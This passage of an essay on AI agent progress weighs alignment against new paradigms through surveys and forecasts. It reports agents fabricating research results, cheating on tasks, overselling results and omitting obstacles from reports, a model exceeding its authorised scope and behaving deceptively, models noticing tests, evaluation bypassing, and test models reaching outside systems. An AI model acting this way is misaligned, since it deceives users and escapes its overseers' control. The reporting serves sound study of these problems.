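Estimates of misconduct vary even more with what people count. Transformer describes a test in which OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to real requests that people had made to an earlier model. On about 1 in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, Sol did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. Someone who gave it 20 tasks each working day would run into this about once a month. That rate is far lower than the cheating on over half of some tasks in Redwood Research's account, or Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% for agents' reports. But OpenAI counted only serious misconduct in everyday work, while Redwood Research's researcher was pushing agents to their limits and Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim.

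OpenAI attributes Sol's misconduct to eagerness to complete the task and to reading the user's instructions too permissively. Both faults lead an agent to do too much, while Opus 4.5 had the opposite problem. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many warnings of serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

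In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it didn't meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests.

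So one kind of intent alignment can improve while another gets worse. The toy model doesn't show this because it combines them all in *d*. Persisting when a job gets hard raises *d*, but doing things the user never authorised lowers it. A developer that trains only for persistence could easily stop an agent from giving up too early but make it continue when it should stop.

The cancellation shows that poor alignment can limit deployment. The trust argument applies here too, except that the developer, rather than the customer, didn't trust the model. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to improve alignment, but it isn't evidence that the same model with better aims would solve harder problems.

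OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to reuse the base model in later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the new model follows users' directions more closely when creating documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost.

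It is unclear whether correcting GPT-6.1's aims produced those gains, because the benchmark comparison is with a rival's model rather than with GPT-6.1, and other training could have contributed. If the correction did produce them, they would be the evidence that the alignment route lacks. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing success rates for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same long tasks, along with what it changed between them.

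The correction also seems to have been incomplete. According to OpenAI's safety report, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good results may be weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. It did very well on reward hacking in a test by the startup Gray Swan, though an agent that almost never games a test can still mislead its user about its work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives GPT-6.2's rate as 0.8% across 25 scenarios, the lowest of any model tested, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

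Poor alignment can also slow the growth of ability if a developer no longer considers it safe to continue training. OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower development after security incidents in which their test models gained access to outside systems. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Better-aligned models might have made the pause unnecessary, which would have brought more capable agents sooner. But the ability would still have come from the training, which OpenAI was able to restart by restricting what the models could reach.

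## Surveys and forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Hardly anyone has asked AI researchers whether better alignment or a new paradigm would do more for agents. Survey questions are usually about whether scaling current methods will lead to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting" and describes two positions on it, without mentioning alignment in either. The positions also overlap. Supporters of scaling allow for tools, retrieval and gradual architectural improvements, while its mildest critics think targeted innovations are needed, such as improved architectures.

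### Three quarters of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the most quoted survey in March 2025, with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers had doubts about scaling up large language models, but the survey question covered all current approaches. This difference affects who counts as a sceptic. Someone who expects today's research on world models to lead to AGI could answer that current approaches will succeed and still firmly support the paradigm route.

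The figure of 475 is probably too high as well, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. According to AAAI (2025), 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* gives 36% for another theme. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 170 people who were interested enough in the subject to choose it.

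Even with a perfect sample, the result wouldn't support the paradigm route, because people can doubt scaling for different reasons. One respondent may think agents need better aims, another that they need to learn on the job, and a third that AGI is centuries away whatever anyone does. The question was also about reaching AGI, and a researcher could believe scaling will never get there but still consider it the quickest way to improve next year's agents.

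In other answers, respondents showed some interest in new methods but didn't agree on which. The Decoder reports that about 60% expected human-like reasoning to need a large symbolic part, meaning explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered on embodied AI, 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research. The report's chapter on ethics and safety calls current approaches to alignment "extremely brittle", but respondents weren't asked which weakness held systems back most. The survey is also old for this subject, since the panel finished its work in spring 2025.

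### Betting on the transformer

Forecasting sites ask narrower questions. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) asked about language modelling in December 2025. A month before the question closed, forecasters put the chance at 94%, and the leading language models were still transformers, as far as their developers had disclosed. The successor question, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), asks about 1 January 2027. In November 2025, its 19 forecasters put the chance at 98%.

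Manifold, where people trade with play money, has a market called *Is attention all you need?* on nearly the same proposition. It follows a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, and in April 2026 its traders gave transformers only a 64% chance. A gap of 34 percentage points between such similar questions suggests that small forecasting markets are unreliable. One trader had stopped betting against transformers after concluding that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead, a prediction that favours the same-recipe route.

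Forecasts of whether the current approach will lead to AGI vary with how broadly the question defines that approach. Barnett's Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*, the broadest version, had a median answer of 95% in October 2024. On Manifold, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026, and *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence* stood at 19% in May. The last market closes in 2030, so its figure also reflects doubts that AGI will arrive by then.

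The market at 44% counts a model as a transformer if it relates different parts of a text to one another mainly through attention, regardless of whether it uses external memory or when its weights change. A transformer that updated its weights on every job would still count as one, even though many supporters of the paradigm route want exactly that kind of model. A language model that used something other than attention, but was trained like today's models and frozen on release, would count as a different architecture. Questions about the transformer are therefore of little use in judging whether agents need a new way of learning.

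Other questions have looser terms. An advance on the order of a near-infinite context window would count for Manifold's *When will the next paradigm in LLMs (after reasoning) be released?* In July 2025, traders on a related market gave a 25% chance of a major breakthrough in continual learning before 2026. Google published Nested Learning that November, and some people called it a breakthrough, but Bing Liu told Transformer that it probably only made a model forget a little less.

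### Four predictions with dates

Around the start of 2025, Gunnar Zarncke predicted in a forum post that people would eventually be disappointed by that year's agents. He thought the agents would keep improving but that people wouldn't trust them enough, because nobody had solved alignment. He expected people to grow more confident in agents' practical abilities but still wonder whether an agent had its own goals, or whether the company behind it, a website or an attacker could influence it.

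Some disappointment did follow. In one tally of public AGI forecasts, only one person moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed theirs between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters can lose confidence in agents for many reasons, so the disappointment doesn't confirm Zarncke's explanation. The clearest support for it came later, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't stay within its authorised scope. Zarncke had allowed that the biggest problems might appear only after 2025. One commenter replied to his post that if alignment was holding agents back, companies had a stronger incentive to solve it than people assumed. OpenAI's quick release of a retrained model is consistent with that.

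In the second prediction, the LessWrong commenter who thought language models were very bad at doing things promised to put at least 75% on superintelligence arriving soon if competent agents appeared. Someone replied that agents shouldn't fail the test because of poor vision, which had hurt the models at Pokémon, or poor motivation, which had hurt the shopkeeper. They suggested that an agent should pass if it often completed messy software tasks that take a skilled person a week and require checking back with whoever set the task.

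By December 2026 agents had roughly met this test's length requirement, since GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is about a work week. They probably hadn't met the rest. Most of METR's tasks are tidy, and agents don't have to clear up ambiguities with a client. OpenAI's own research tasks are closer to ordinary work, and agents still failed most of the longer ones.

Another participant in that discussion expected models trained in 2026, with much more reinforcement learning on tool use, to give the first reasonable idea of what the method could do. The participant thought it would not be clear until 2027 which limits were inherent to the method and which were temporary early problems. The rapid growth in time horizons during 2026 fits the first half of this forecast.

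Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest of the four predictions, that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. A few months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. The former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought a solution was three to five big papers away. According to The Information, Sutskever expected that AI able to learn as well as a person would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

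With a few weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if a solution means a widely used model that keeps learning from each customer's work. He could reply that agents with notes, summaries and very large context windows now learn well enough, and the word "satisfying" is too vague to settle the matter. A company might also have a working method and be holding it back. The computer scientist Yejin Choi points out that a model that keeps learning after release may no longer be the model that passed the safety tests.

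The fourth prediction is still open. In April 2026, Redwood Research estimated about a 70% chance that the overselling, early stopping and cheating it described would, within a year, be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the top few obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. The second outcome implies the first, so this leaves about 25% for a large but incomplete improvement and about 30% for the problem remaining a leading obstacle.

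These figures apply only if the tasks get harder as agents improve, staying as close to the limit of the agents' ability, as hard to check and as far from the developer's main uses as the original tasks were. An agent that now finishes every job it used to abandon could still fail on longer ones. But the first forecast could come true without any change in conduct if some other weakness became a bigger obstacle.

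Redwood Research was more confident that AI models would stop quitting tasks early than that they would stop overselling their results. It thought similar misbehaviour was very likely to persist on work whose quality even experts disagree about. The deadline for these forecasts is April 2027. OpenAI's recent models fit the forecasts so far, since they have improved more at persisting with tasks than at reporting honestly. However, Redwood's essay was mainly about Anthropic's models, and nobody has published a repeat of its tests under the same conditions.

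### What the longer forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In a 2026 update, the group preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *u* is uplift today, *U* the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and *D* the time in which *u* − 1 doubles, then

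time remaining = *D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the target at 20 and the doubling time at five months. With those values, it would take about 21 months to reach the target. But he considered 1.04 a rough lower bound for current uplift, and starting there would take about 44 months.

This calculation doesn't treat new methods separately. The group's full model combines computing power and better algorithms into a single quantity, effective compute, and has algorithms improving at a fairly steady rate until AI speeds up the research. A new way of learning would count as part of that steady improvement, so the forecast could turn out right whether developers refined current methods or replaced them.

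In the update, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, finds it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be the bottleneck for the automated coder. The uplift trend already reflects the problems they have caused so far. But if technical skill can't substitute for them and they improve more slowly, they will increasingly limit how fast agents improve. For this and other reasons, he lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Of these forecasts, only this one person's adjustment treats alignment as a limit on capability.

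The group has also graded its earlier scenario, AI 2027, and concluded that events are moving at about 70 to 90% of the predicted pace. AI 2027 predicted some developments too early, such as China concentrating its AI projects. Although the group graded its own work, the result supports continued rapid progress more than it supports any explanation for that progress. The group's current forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause like OpenAI's wouldn't count against them.

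The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records about a much higher standard. A system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. The definition doesn't specify how the system is built, so the date doesn't show which route the experts had in mind.

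On METR's benchmark, the median expert expected agents to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, about 20 years before AGI. Part of that gap must come from the demanding definition of AGI, but the gap also suggests that these experts don't expect success on software tasks to carry over quickly to every other occupation. They may have been too cautious even about software. They expected the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

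### Where the money has gone

Most of the money has gone into scaling. Fortune (2025) reported that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy supplies, and that predictions of imminent AGI helped justify the expense. Some well-known researchers are pursuing other approaches. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is looking for a better way for AI to learn, and LeCun left Meta to found a company that works on world models.

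Spending is a poor guide to which view is right, because investors pay for the size of a possible return as well as its likelihood. A company with a 5% chance of returning a hundred times the investment is worth backing even though it will probably fail. Astral Codex Ten argues that large companies, by contrast, won't risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, so their spending shows what pays now, not what they expect to need later. The hardware they buy would also be useful under any of the three routes, since a new learning method and training that corrects what agents aim at both need computing power too.
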